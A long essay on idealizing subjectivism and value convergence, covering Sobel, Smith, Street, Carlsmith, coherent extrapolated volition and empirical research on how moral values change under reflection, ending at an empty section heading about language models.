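Sobel's answer also brings back his own earlier objection. Testers can clear their palates with water between samples, but someone comparing whole lives would need amnesia to keep one life from affecting how they judge the next. Sobel says that an idealization loses its best rationale to the extent that it can't give people a perfect forecast of their options, and he admits that he hasn't answered the arguments that no one could have such a forecast. So the rationale for idealizing is good for choices between ice creams or bakeries, but weaker for choices between whole lives.

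Enoch published a reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that an idealized self has any special authority over the actual one.

### Idealizing less, or not at all

Some subjectivists don't appeal to an informed self. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, holds that a person's well-being consists in getting what she actually desires. He rejects two reasons for requiring desires to be informed: that desires based on false beliefs don't count, and that desires we lack only through ignorance do. The first reason looks weaker if we consider a man who wants gin but has a glass of petrol in front of him. Drinking it wouldn't give him what he already wants, so we don't need to ask what he would want if he knew everything.

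The second is harder to reject. A man who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, yet he might love it. As Sobel describes it, Donald Hubin's approach looks for what the man already wants for its own sake. Perhaps he wants food he will enjoy, and pineapple is a means to that. If he gets something else he thought he wanted and is disappointed, that is a sign he never wanted it for its own sake. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, starts from the idea that the standards for judging a life shouldn't be alien to the person living it, and gives most weight to the desires she identifies with. Enoch thinks Hubin and Noggle face his question too, since they also have to explain why some desires count and others don't.

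Dorsey agrees with Sobel that subjectivists have to idealize, but he thinks most of them do it the wrong way. In "Subjectivism without Desire" (2012), he proposed that something is good for a person if she would believe it good for her once her beliefs about her own good were coherent and complete. This makes her more consistent without requiring her to live other lives, so her informed self has nothing to forget and no reason to think herself superior to her actual self. But some philosophers find it hard to accept that things could be good for us because we believe they are. It seems more natural that chocolate is better for me than vanilla because I like it more.

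Eden Lin makes a simpler proposal in "Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize" (2019). To find out whether something would benefit you, we should look at your attitudes in the situation where you have it. The man would love the pineapple if he ate it, so it would be good for him. Marta would be bored in a string quartet, so a seat in one wouldn't be good for her, whatever her cello-playing informed self may want. Lin gets both results without an adviser. The test also works for the man on his way to see James Bond, since he would have enjoyed the drama if he had gone to it.

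Lin's view has difficulty with situations that shape the attitudes by which we judge them. Taking heroin makes people want more of it, and a woman whose husband keeps her at home may come to like staying there. People often cite such adaptive preferences as a reason for idealizing, because the woman would presumably want more if she were better informed or more independent.

Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences are a reason not to idealize, because it is a mistake to erase or replace them by asking what people would want in better conditions. Suppose the woman has taken up embroidery and loves it. If we counted only what she would want had she always been free, we might have to say that the embroidery does her no good, although it may be the best thing in her life. Lemaire also thinks that a subjectivist who doesn't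 idealize can explain why her well-being shouldn't be limited to satisfying the preferences she has now. One explanation could be that, even if she is content at home, she would be much better off if she could leave the house, study and make friends, because she would come to care about those things too and would then have much more of what she cared about.

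## Would reflection lead everyone to the same values?

Marta's informed self only had to advise Marta, but whether a fully informed agent would be content with reality may depend on which agent we ask about. If reflection led everyone to the same values, all fully informed agents would at least judge the world by the same standard. Otherwise, one might be content with a world that appalled another.

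### Reasons to expect agreement

Moral realism gives one reason to expect agreement. If there are facts about what is good, people who reflect well should tend to find them, much as astronomers who once disagreed about the planets now agree. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, many philosophers have defended the thesis that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among rational people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts. That probably goes too far, because realists can expect convergence without being committed to it. Historians who had read every surviving document could still disagree about what Cleopatra felt for Caesar, although there was a fact about it.

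Another reason is that human beings are alike. Nearly everyone hates pain, loves a few other people and resents being cheated. Many moral disputes also rest on disagreements about facts. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, a dispute that full information would end.

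Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that something is desirable only if all fully rational agents would want it, and he thought there was reason to hope they would agree. He worried that what a person happens to want is arbitrary. If I have reason to help a stranger only because I happen to be kind, a cruel person has no such reason, but Smith thought morality gives reasons to everyone. He expected people's moral beliefs to converge as religion lost influence and critical thinking improved, and he expected their desires to follow their beliefs.

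According to the blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), Smith also compares values to beliefs that we justify by thought alone. Perhaps such beliefs are true just because we would all accept them after reflecting fully, and things are valuable because we would all want them after doing the same. The post concludes that we have as much reason to expect convergence in one case as in the other. But two careful people who get different answers to a sum can usually find the mistake by going over it together, while two who disagree about whether equality matters more than total happiness may go over it for years without finding one.

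### Smith's second thoughts

Thirty years later, Smith (2024) conceded in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that his defense of convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and T. M. Scanlon, who bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each considers the other's premises while reaching a reflective equilibrium, and rejects them on what seem to be good grounds.

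To show that one of them had reasoned badly, we would first have to say whose premises were credible. We can't say the credible premises are the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because Smith wanted to use the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that there is any such truth.

Smith now defends a narrower kind of agreement. An agent is something that forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, and a good agent does this reliably. But an agent can't do this very reliably if its future self may undo its work or other agents may get in its way. It would be more secure if all agents wanted one another to have the abilities they need and wanted to avoid interfering with anyone. Smith concludes that ideal agents have these two desires whatever else they want. He no longer minds if their other desires are arbitrary, since that leaves people free to live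 in different ways.

This argument explains why I would benefit if others wanted to help me and leave me alone, but it is less clear why I must want to leave *them* alone. A dictator with a loyal army may get what he wants very reliably. Smith would reply that the dictator's success is fragile because the army might turn on him. That is true of most dictators, but the risk seems to come from how armies behave rather than from what it is to be an agent. Smith also admits that the two desires are vague, and that his argument doesn't settle how much weight they have against the agent's other desires.

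### Tastes and ideals

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, had already asked what Smith's original claim would require. Smith likes beer and you may like wine, and it is hard to believe that full rationality would change this. Smith had replied that our preferences are part of our circumstances. We can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar, so in that sense we converge.

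Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from Gibbard. Someone who dislikes spinach is usually happy to eat it if he comes to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy it. For Smith's agents to converge fully, they would have to agree about which of their preferences were mere tastes and share all their ideals.

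Some of these ideals have little to do with morality. A man may want to dress well even at times when he has stopped caring about clothes, without thinking that badly dressed people are irrational or wicked. If Smith were right, becoming fully rational would give everyone this ideal, take it away from him, or at least show him that it had never been optional, but it is hard to see what argument could do any of these.

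Sobel also doubts that reasons depend on convergence. Suppose a woman reflects perfectly and makes it her ideal to preserve old violins, but other perfectly rational agents don't care about violins. On Smith's original view, their indifference would mean that her ideal gave her no reason to do anything. Sobel finds it coherent that her optional projects give reasons to her and not to other people. *Converging on values* (1999) suggests that someone who doubts that all agents would converge can reject Smith's account of reasons, or accept that reasons vary from person to person, without denying that reasons exist.

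### Starting from somewhere else

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that what is valuable for someone depends on the values that person starts with. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she argued that natural selection has greatly influenced our basic values. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that killing another man's children was called for. They could reflect on this feeling, but only by using their other values, which evolution would also have influenced. Realists then have to explain why evolution would have pushed us towards the moral truth, when it seems enough to say that our values helped our ancestors reproduce.

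Street's own view is a form of *constructivism*. She holds that what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values and the non-evaluative facts. On this view, I can discover through reflection that one of my values doesn't fit with the others, but not that all of them were wrong from the start. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else, would have reason to torture them.

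That sounds terrible, but Street argues that such a creature would be far stranger than we tend to imagine. A human tyrant usually loves somebody, wants admiration, and can feel shame, and reflecting on these could change the tyrant's other values. On her view, humans might still agree after reflecting because their values are fairly similar to begin with. But that agreement would be luck, and creatures with a different history would have no reason to share it.

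### Galaxy Joe

Even if people's values differ, each person might have a single set of values that full information would reveal. Joe Carlsmith has said that idealizing subjectivism is something like his best guess about the nature of value, but in *On the limits of idealized values* he doubts that it can identify a single set of values for anyone.

Carlsmith thinks no human brain could hold everything a fully informed person would know, although philosophers often write as if such a person would be much like the original but with more knowledge. He therefore imagines "galaxy Joe", a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, in which light bounces in complicated patterns between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something the original Joe lacks the concepts to understand. Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness and to abstract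 jazz, but says it probably isn't conscious.

Suppose Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be an enormous mistake. We are assuming that Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he might also come to love the mirrors if somebody rewired his brain, and he wouldn't take that as evidence that the mirrors were good. So he has to decide whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or now has alien values.

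### Who chooses the process?

To answer this, we need to know which ways of changing a person count as improvements. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose.

We could look for a way of reflecting that is best whatever a person's own attitudes are. The obvious candidate is reflecting with full information. This would prevent factual mistakes, such as looking after a robot because you think it is a conscious puppy. It would also remove the option of putting off a decision in case you learn something new. But full information may not resolve conflicts between a person's values. A man torn between his principles and his sympathy for a friend could know every fact about the case and still be torn. We might add that he should be calm, or empathetic, or prefer simple principles, but the facts don't explain why, for example, calm reflection is better than passionate reflection.

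We could instead use the process of reflection that the person favors. This seems to fit the spirit of subjectivism, but people may be as unsure about how to reflect as about what to value. This approach also gives their opinions about reflection a strange authority. Suppose Harriet wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't want this. We naturally side with the wish, but both are just attitudes of hers, and a subjectivist needs some reason to let one overrule the other. And if her present opinions settle which process is right, she can't be mistaken about it. Some people would choose a process that protected their favorite beliefs from all criticism, so they would never become fully informed.

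That suggests using the process people *would* favor if they were idealized. But then we have to say how to idealize them, and "in the way they would choose if they were idealized" is circular. We could require only that the person who comes out of a process approve of it, but brainwashing can pass that test. Someone we had turned into a paperclip fanatic might be very grateful to us. We could add checks, such as having ten copies of the person think about each step for a thousand years, but Carlsmith wonders why we should stop at ten copies or a thousand years, and who will check the copies.

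### Insight and manipulation

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it he would say that it had opened his eyes. Full information presumably includes what it is like to read the book, so he can't become fully informed without reading it.

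One test for manipulation is whether the persuasion would work for any message. If a brilliant speaker could convince you of anything, you probably shouldn't trust a change of heart that he causes. But most of us would have loved a different hometown if we had grown up there, and we don't think that anyone has manipulated us. The test also misses manipulation that works only with a particular message, as the egoist novel may. If someone persuades us that two plus two is five, we can say that we have gone wrong because the answer is four. If there is no independent truth about value, the altruist has nothing similar to appeal to.

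This makes it hard to combine full information with values that are continuous with ours. Each step towards galaxy Joe might look like learning rather than replacement. But as the steps add up, the original person becomes less able to tell whether they were learning, and must rely on a successor who would approve of the steps either way. We could stop early, with a version of Joe who is still recognizable but not fully informed. Carlsmith says he puts a lot of trust in an imagined "ghost" of himself like this, which can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives vividly, but is not much cleverer than he is.

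So we can learn less from a fully informed agent's contentment than we might have hoped. If galaxy Joe looked at all of history and was satisfied, we would still have to ask whether he understood the suffering better than we do or had stopped minding it.

Carlsmith thinks he can still learn from what his possible idealized selves have in common. Most of them would presumably reject torturing cats, for example, and he doesn't conclude that all values are equally good. But he thinks none of these selves can settle the question for him. He can treat them all as advisers, but at some point he has to choose what to value, and in doing so he partly creates himself rather than discovering who he already is. A critic might say that this gives up what made idealizing attractive, because a person who creates values can't easily get them wrong. That seems partly true, although he could still be wrong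 about many facts and about what his choices commit him to.

### Knowing what to do and not caring

In another essay, Carlsmith asks whether we could understand everything and still not care at all about what we should do. He imagines discovering a proof that the most important thing in the universe is to produce as much helium as possible. We check the proof and find no errors, but we still don't care about helium, and more reflection doesn't change that.

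Some realists have to allow this possibility, because they think an agent can know a moral fact without caring about it. Other realists think that anyone who truly understood what was good about helium would be drawn to it. Carlsmith finds this second view more appealing, but nobody has given a good account of how a fact could change the desires of every creature that grasps it, regardless of what the creature wanted before. This is less of a problem for idealizing subjectivists, who think that what we should do depends on what we would care about with full understanding. But their view implies that a perfectly coherent machine that cares only about paperclips should make paperclips.

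On the first view, a fully informed agent could know what is good without liking it. It might know that a universe full of helium was exactly as it should be, and still find it dreary. It might also be delighted with a universe it knew to be bad. Realism would then give us reason to expect fully informed agents to agree about what is good, but not to like the same worlds.

### Two people reflect

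We can study how starting points affect reflection more precisely with a formal model. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a list of sentences, some of which imply or rule out others. A person has *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, which consists of one or more principles from the same list. Together these get a score:

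Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F

A measures how well the theory accounts for her commitments, S measures how systematic the theory is, and F measures how faithful she has been to the commitments she started with. The model lets us choose other weights, but these are the ones Beisbart and colleagues used in their main examples. For a topic with seven sentences (not counting their negations), the three parts are:

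- A = 1 − (a/7)², where a goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that she hasn't accepted.
- S = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences on which the theory takes a position.
- F = 1 − (f/7)², where f is the number of original commitments that she has dropped or reversed.

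She first picks the theory that scores highest with her current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory. She repeats these steps until nothing changes, which always happens eventually in the model.

The seven sentences in their example have no content, but we can supply some:

1. You should always do whatever saves the most lives.
2. You should never kill an innocent person, and when choosing whom to rescue, you should choose the larger group.
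3. You should steal a boat if that is the only way to save five people from drowning.
4. You should push a man off a bridge if his body will stop a runaway trolley from killing five others.
5. If you can reach only one of two sinking ships, you should go to the one with more people aboard.
6. A surgeon should not kill one patient to save five others with the organs.
7. You should not kill one innocent person to save one other.

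The first principle implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. The second implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4.

Priya starts by accepting 3, 4 and 5. The best theory for her is the first principle alone, which brings her score to 0.994. She then accepts everything else that follows from it, including the denial of 6, and her score rises to 1. Quentin starts by accepting 5, 6 and 7. His case is symmetrical to hers, and he ends up with the second principle.

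| | Starts with | Ends with | Score for own final position | Score for the other's final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 3, 4, 5 | Principle 1 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Quentin | 5, 6, 7 | Principle 2 | 1.000 | 0.992 |

Priya and Quentin didn't contradict each other at the beginning, since one person could consistently accept all five of the sentences they started with. After reflecting, they disagree about the man on the bridge, the surgeon, and both principles. Both positions are stable, since neither person can raise their score by reflecting further.

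Now suppose Rosa starts with all five sentences. Both final positions score 0.992 for her, and the program chooses between equally good theories at random, so she may end up agreeing with either Priya or Quentin. This is a simple case of *path dependence*, in which the same person can reach different values from the same starting point. If Rosa had begun by rejecting 6, she would always have ended up with Priya's principle.

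The disagreement would remain even without the small reward for being faithful to one's starting point. Priya would still reach the first principle, and she would have no reason to leave it, because both final positions would then score 1 for everybody.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments. In 95% of them, the person reached the highest score available from that starting point. In three-quarters of those cases, the final theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. So people in the model usually do well by their own standards, but these figures don't measure whether they agree with each other.

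Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built another model to study agreement directly. They guaranteed that each agent would reach an equilibrium and put many constraints on how the agents deliberated. Even so, they found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

Real people can learn new facts and hear new arguments, which might rule out many of the positions that are stable in these models. But Priya and Quentin agree on the facts of the trolley and organ transplant cases. More information would lead them to the same view only if it changed how they felt about killing.

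### A proposal that needs agreement

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, depends on people like Priya and Quentin agreeing on enough. A superintelligent machine would act on what we would want if we were better informed and more like the people we wish we were, but only where those wishes agreed. It could send a rescue boat to the fuller ship, which Priya and Quentin both want, but it would have no clear instruction about the man on the bridge.

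Yudkowsky wanted our wiser selves to need relatively little agreement to stop us from doing something we would regret, but much more to impose a particular future that we couldn't understand. Galaxy Joe might be right to warn us about the puppies, but it is sensible to require much more agreement before anyone builds the mirrors.

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power, in reasonably good conditions, would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They think this is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true.

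If realism is true, they expect the correct view to strike most people as very strange. People might accept it and not care, as with the helium. Or, if moral beliefs always motivate us, people might avoid learning the correct view, as many of us avoid lectures about how much we should give to charity. If realism is false, they see no reason why reflection would lead different people to exactly the same values. Two people could both become utilitarians who value only pleasure and still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain would produce the most of them.

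They doubt that people's agreement today shows that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. Almost everyone values health, for example, but partly because it is useful for nearly any goal. With much better technology, someone who valued only pleasure might choose a life of constant bliss with hardly any desires, while someone who valued getting what one wants would find that life empty. They compare this to people who set off from the same spot and are still close together after ten meters, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

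Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt the popular intermediate view that humans would agree with one another after reflection, but not with aliens or AI systems. They think shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to the same precise values. If humans did agree that closely, the cause would probably be something about the world itself, which might lead other beings to the same values too.

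Their standard is very demanding, because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Two people who disagree about the best kind of bliss might each regard the other's ideal future as a terrible waste. Our question requires much less agreement. The same two people could agree that it is bad for a child to burn to death, and be troubled by the same parts of history. People may well converge more on what is terrible than on what is best, as Carlsmith's descendants do when they reject torturing cats. If so, fully informed people might agree about why it is hard to be content with the world as it has been, but disagree about what would satisfy them.

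Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about compromise than about convergence. For example, people with fairly ordinary values could have the Milky Way and utilitarians all the other galaxies we can reach. Each group might then get nearly everything it wanted. This works well if each group mainly wants room to build something, but less well if one group cares about what happens in the other's territory. Someone who can't bear the thought of animals in agony won't be content just because it's happening in another galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that others could exploit this by threatening to cause such suffering unless they got their way.

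## How much do moral beliefs change when people reflect?

Priya and Quentin settled into stable positions, but they exist only in a formal model. Real people's values also change for reasons that have nothing to do with reflection. Suppose a man cares much more about tradition at sixty than he did at thirty. The change may have come from thinking hard about it, but it may also have come from aging, moving to a conservative town, or living through decades in which most people he knew were changing in the same direction. So we can't learn how stable his values are under reflection just by asking him the same questions at both ages.

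### Age, events and the times

Psychologists can separate some of these causes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. They estimated a separate average for each year of age and treated the effects of survey year and generation as irregular departures from those averages. Over a lifetime, personality traits changed about as much as things like self-esteem and life satisfaction, and often more. Yet Americans in a separate sample expected traits to change less than nearly anything else.

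This method would be harder to trust for moral beliefs. A person's age is the current year minus their birth year, so the data alone can't fully separate the effects of age, generation and historical period. If a society grew steadily more tolerant for forty years, researchers using this method might mistake some of that change for an effect of getting older.

The best-known measure of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who asks people to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security, tradition, benevolence and hedonism. *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (2009), by Anat Bardi and colleagues, reports four longitudinal studies of these ratings. When people came to rate one value higher, they tended to rate compatible values slightly higher too, and conflicting ones lower. People who had been through more life-changing events changed more, and age no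 longer predicted how much someone changed once these events were accounted for.

This pattern could arise without reflection, even though reflection is supposed to make a person's values fit together. A new father, for example, may start to care more about security and less about excitement without ever thinking about how the two are related.

Moral foundations are closer to moral beliefs than Schwartz's values are. According to the theory that Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, our moral judgments rest on a few kinds of intuition, about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. If these were deep and lasting dispositions, people should answer questions about them similarly from year to year. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), Kevin Smith and colleagues found that individuals' answers varied substantially over time, and that these changes did little to explain changes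 in their politics. In *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith found evidence that political beliefs influence moral intuitions instead. If they are right, some people's sense of right and wrong changes more to fit their political side than because of reflection.

### Do people expect their values to change?

If we can't observe how reflection would change someone's values, we might ask them. Most people have some sense of which of their values are settled, but this sense may be unreliable.

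Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate how important Schwartz's values were to them. Some also rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The psychologists then compared, for example, what thirty-year-olds predicted with what forty-year-olds remembered, since both groups were describing their thirties. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but persisted after fifty. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people of all ages think they have finally become the person they will remain.

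Jarrett (2013) was unconvinced, pointing out in *The "end of history illusion" illusion* that nobody had measured how much these people's values actually changed, and that the older ones might have remembered more change than there was. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly checked this for personality, but not for values. In a separate survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart, personalities had changed about as much as Quoidbach's participants remembered theirs changing.

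Jarrett also noted that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 6 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 4 or at 8. Her best single guess is 6, so the psychologists would record that she expects no change. Either way, ten years later she will remember a change of two points. She would then appear to have had the illusion, even though she made no mistake.

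Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated something like this, and asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person, or would change. The question doesn't require a direction of change, and the gap between remembered and expected change remained. But the gap may not be universal. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change in their basic values than they remembered, while Chinese participants expected about as much. The British participants also felt more distant from their past selves, so the gap may partly reflect how people think about their past rather than a failure to foresee their future. Some predictions of stability are also reasonable. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults said they had become more open over the past ten years but expected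 no further change, which roughly matches research on aging.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, did what Jarrett had asked for. They had 155 college students rate their values and personality, predict how they would rate themselves in a year, and rate themselves again when the year was over. They did the same over four months with 203 students who were about to graduate. On average, the students' ratings changed much more than they had predicted, and more than they remembered afterwards.

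Some of this measured change is probably noise, because people answer the same question differently on different days. A man whose concern for security never really changes might rate it 5 in a quiet week and 7 after a burglary next door. His prediction doesn't include this noise, because he makes it in the same sitting as his first rating. Results from a ten-question personality test support this suspicion. It was the only measure on which students did not clearly underestimate their change, and it gave more consistent results than the five-question version when people retook it after two weeks.

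The students erred mostly in one direction, foreseeing that some of their ratings might rise but rarely that any might fall. Those whose ratings fell overall made larger errors than those whose ratings rose, for both values and personality. Mill's young enthusiasts, who later became indolent and selfish, presumably would not have foreseen the change either.

A similar dispute about life satisfaction bears on whether contentment lasts. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used a survey that questioned 2,390 American adults three times, about nine years apart. They found that most people either accurately predicted how much their satisfaction would change or expected too much change. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) concluded from the same survey that people expect too little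 change. They argued that Harris and Busseri had relied on averages, which can hide individual change, just as the average height of all the elevators in a skyscraper stays about the same while each elevator moves.

Harris and Busseri counted 38% of people as accurate, 26% as expecting too much change and 36% as expecting too little. Both sides can cite these figures, because most people were accurate or expected too much change, yet more people expected too little than too much. On either reading, someone's confidence that her values or her contentment will last is fairly weak evidence that they will.

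### A good argument and two minutes to think

Experiments can isolate reflection better than surveys. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave people a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex by mutual consent. People tend to condemn the siblings even when they can't defend their view. Participants then read either a weak or a strong argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The weak argument was that their lovemaking added to the amount of love in the world. The strong argument was that our disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, so it is no reason to condemn siblings who use contraception. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had to think for two minutes before answering.

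If this is right, reflection can change a moral judgment that people usually hold on to, and the change depends on the quality of the reasons, so reflection would be more than drift. But one experiment is not enough to establish that the two minutes made the difference, and the paper's other main result has not held up well. In that experiment, people were more willing to harm one person to save several if they had first worked through trick questions, which reward a second look. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a page in a database of replications, lists two attempts to replicate the paper's findings, both recorded as failures. In the one it describes, the trick questions made no such difference.

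More recent evidence suggests that reflection may push people in the opposite direction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. On the earlier account, reflection should turn more people into Priyas, but on this one it should turn more into Quentins. Psychologists can't yet say whether reflection generally moves people in one direction, or which direction that would be.

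### Fifty minutes on the ethics of meat

The most informative experiment took place in ordinary philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided the students in four large courses into two groups. One group read a ten-page article and discussed it for fifty minutes. In the article, the philosopher James Rachels argues that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The students could also watch a short film about factory farms. The other group did the same with an article on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who studied meat to eat less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

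About a week later, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. If the groups were otherwise alike, about one student in seven had changed their minds. Receipts from campus restaurants showed what 495 of the students bought. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which are more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The effect lasted for at least several weeks.

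Because the charity group lived through the same weeks on the same campus, neither age nor events at the time can explain the difference. The charity group had read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries while children are dying of poverty, and afterwards its members were slightly less inclined to avoid luxuries than the students who had read about meat. An argument can apparently make people less willing to accept its conclusion, though these students may only have understood better what they would have to give up.

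Social influence is much harder to rule out. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and 59% of one assistant's students agreed with Rachels afterwards, compared with only 27% of another's. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same three philosophers ran another study in which 730 students read Rachels, half of the discussion groups watched the film, and most of the assistants ate meat.

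Agreement rose from 37% before the course discussed meat to 54% afterwards, and the film made no difference. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while students who weren't taking these courses bought as much meat as before. Students agreed more if their assistant had told them he or she was a vegetarian. But agreement also rose among students whose assistant had told them he or she wasn't, so these students weren't simply copying their teacher.

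At the end of each discussion, students could pledge not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In one group 5% pledged, and in another 79% did. The pledges were anonymous, but students made them with their classmates in the room, and in one group someone stood up and announced that they would do it. Students gave their opinions later, on their own, and the averages didn't detectably differ from one assistant to another. So the presence of classmates may have affected students' pledges more than their opinions.

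The researchers disagree about what caused the change. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected after the first experiment that social influence mattered most, then the film, and rational argument least, while Cokelet and Singer thought reason might play a bigger role. The finding that the film made no difference to students' opinions counts against Schwitzgebel's ranking the film above argument. Strohminger, another researcher quoted in the article, warned that if one day in class can change people, another nudge might change them back.

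The evidence on how long such changes last is mixed. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment at Occidental College, where students heard about how meat affects the climate and health. Their meat purchases fell by about four percentage points, then drifted back by the end of the year. But a larger analysis of the same kind of teaching, covering more than 100,000 meals over three years, found a drop of 5.6 points and no sign of a return.

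The students' beliefs had surprisingly little to do with what they ate. In the first experiment, the correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and buying meat afterwards was only −0.13, so opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in what students bought. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have cut down a little, perhaps including some who still saw nothing wrong with meat. When students in both groups received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with good vegan food, only 10% of those who used it in each group bought a meal without meat or fish. Inferring the students' values from their lunches would therefore miss much of the effect of the class, though relying only on their questionnaires would overestimate it.

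### People who reflect for a living

Philosophers are probably the most reflective group available to study, since they reflect for decades rather than for an hour, as students do. If reflection leads to stable moral judgments, philosophers' judgments should be more stable than other people's.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They used cases like the man on the bridge, which divided Priya and Quentin, and cases in which pulling a lever diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. People who have just considered the push tend to judge pulling the lever more harshly than people who consider the lever first. Philosophers were as susceptible to this order effect as other academics. Their answers also depended on whether the same outcome was described in terms of the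 people who would be saved or the people who would die. Velleman saw this problem in the idea of presenting a fact vividly.

Some of the philosophers had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion about them. A philosopher could waver on a few famously difficult cases and still have a stable view about most of ethics. But those cases are where people disagree about principles, so a small influence there could lead to large differences later.

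Surveys suggest that philosophers' opinions as a group change slowly. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about their views in 2009 and again in 2020. The share who accepted or leaned towards moral realism rose from 56% to 62%, and the share who would divert the trolley fell from 68% to 63%. The 2020 survey reached a wider range of philosophers, so these changes may be partly due to who answered. Many individuals could also have changed their minds in opposite directions, which would have little effect on the totals.

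The opinions have not converged either. In 2020, when respondents could choose more than one answer, 37% favored virtue ethics, 32% deontology (roughly, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) and 31% consequentialism. They disagree even though they have read many of the same books and can follow each other's arguments. Longer reflection might bring them to agree, but the past few decades give little reason to expect it.

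Philosophers' reflection has also changed their behavior less than one might hope. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad, yet they say they eat it about as often. In a series of studies, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on measures such as giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. One explanation is that people mostly behave like their colleagues, whatever they conclude in private. An ethicist in a department full of meat-eaters doesn't get the new idea of what is normal that a student gets from seeing classmates give up meat.

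### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

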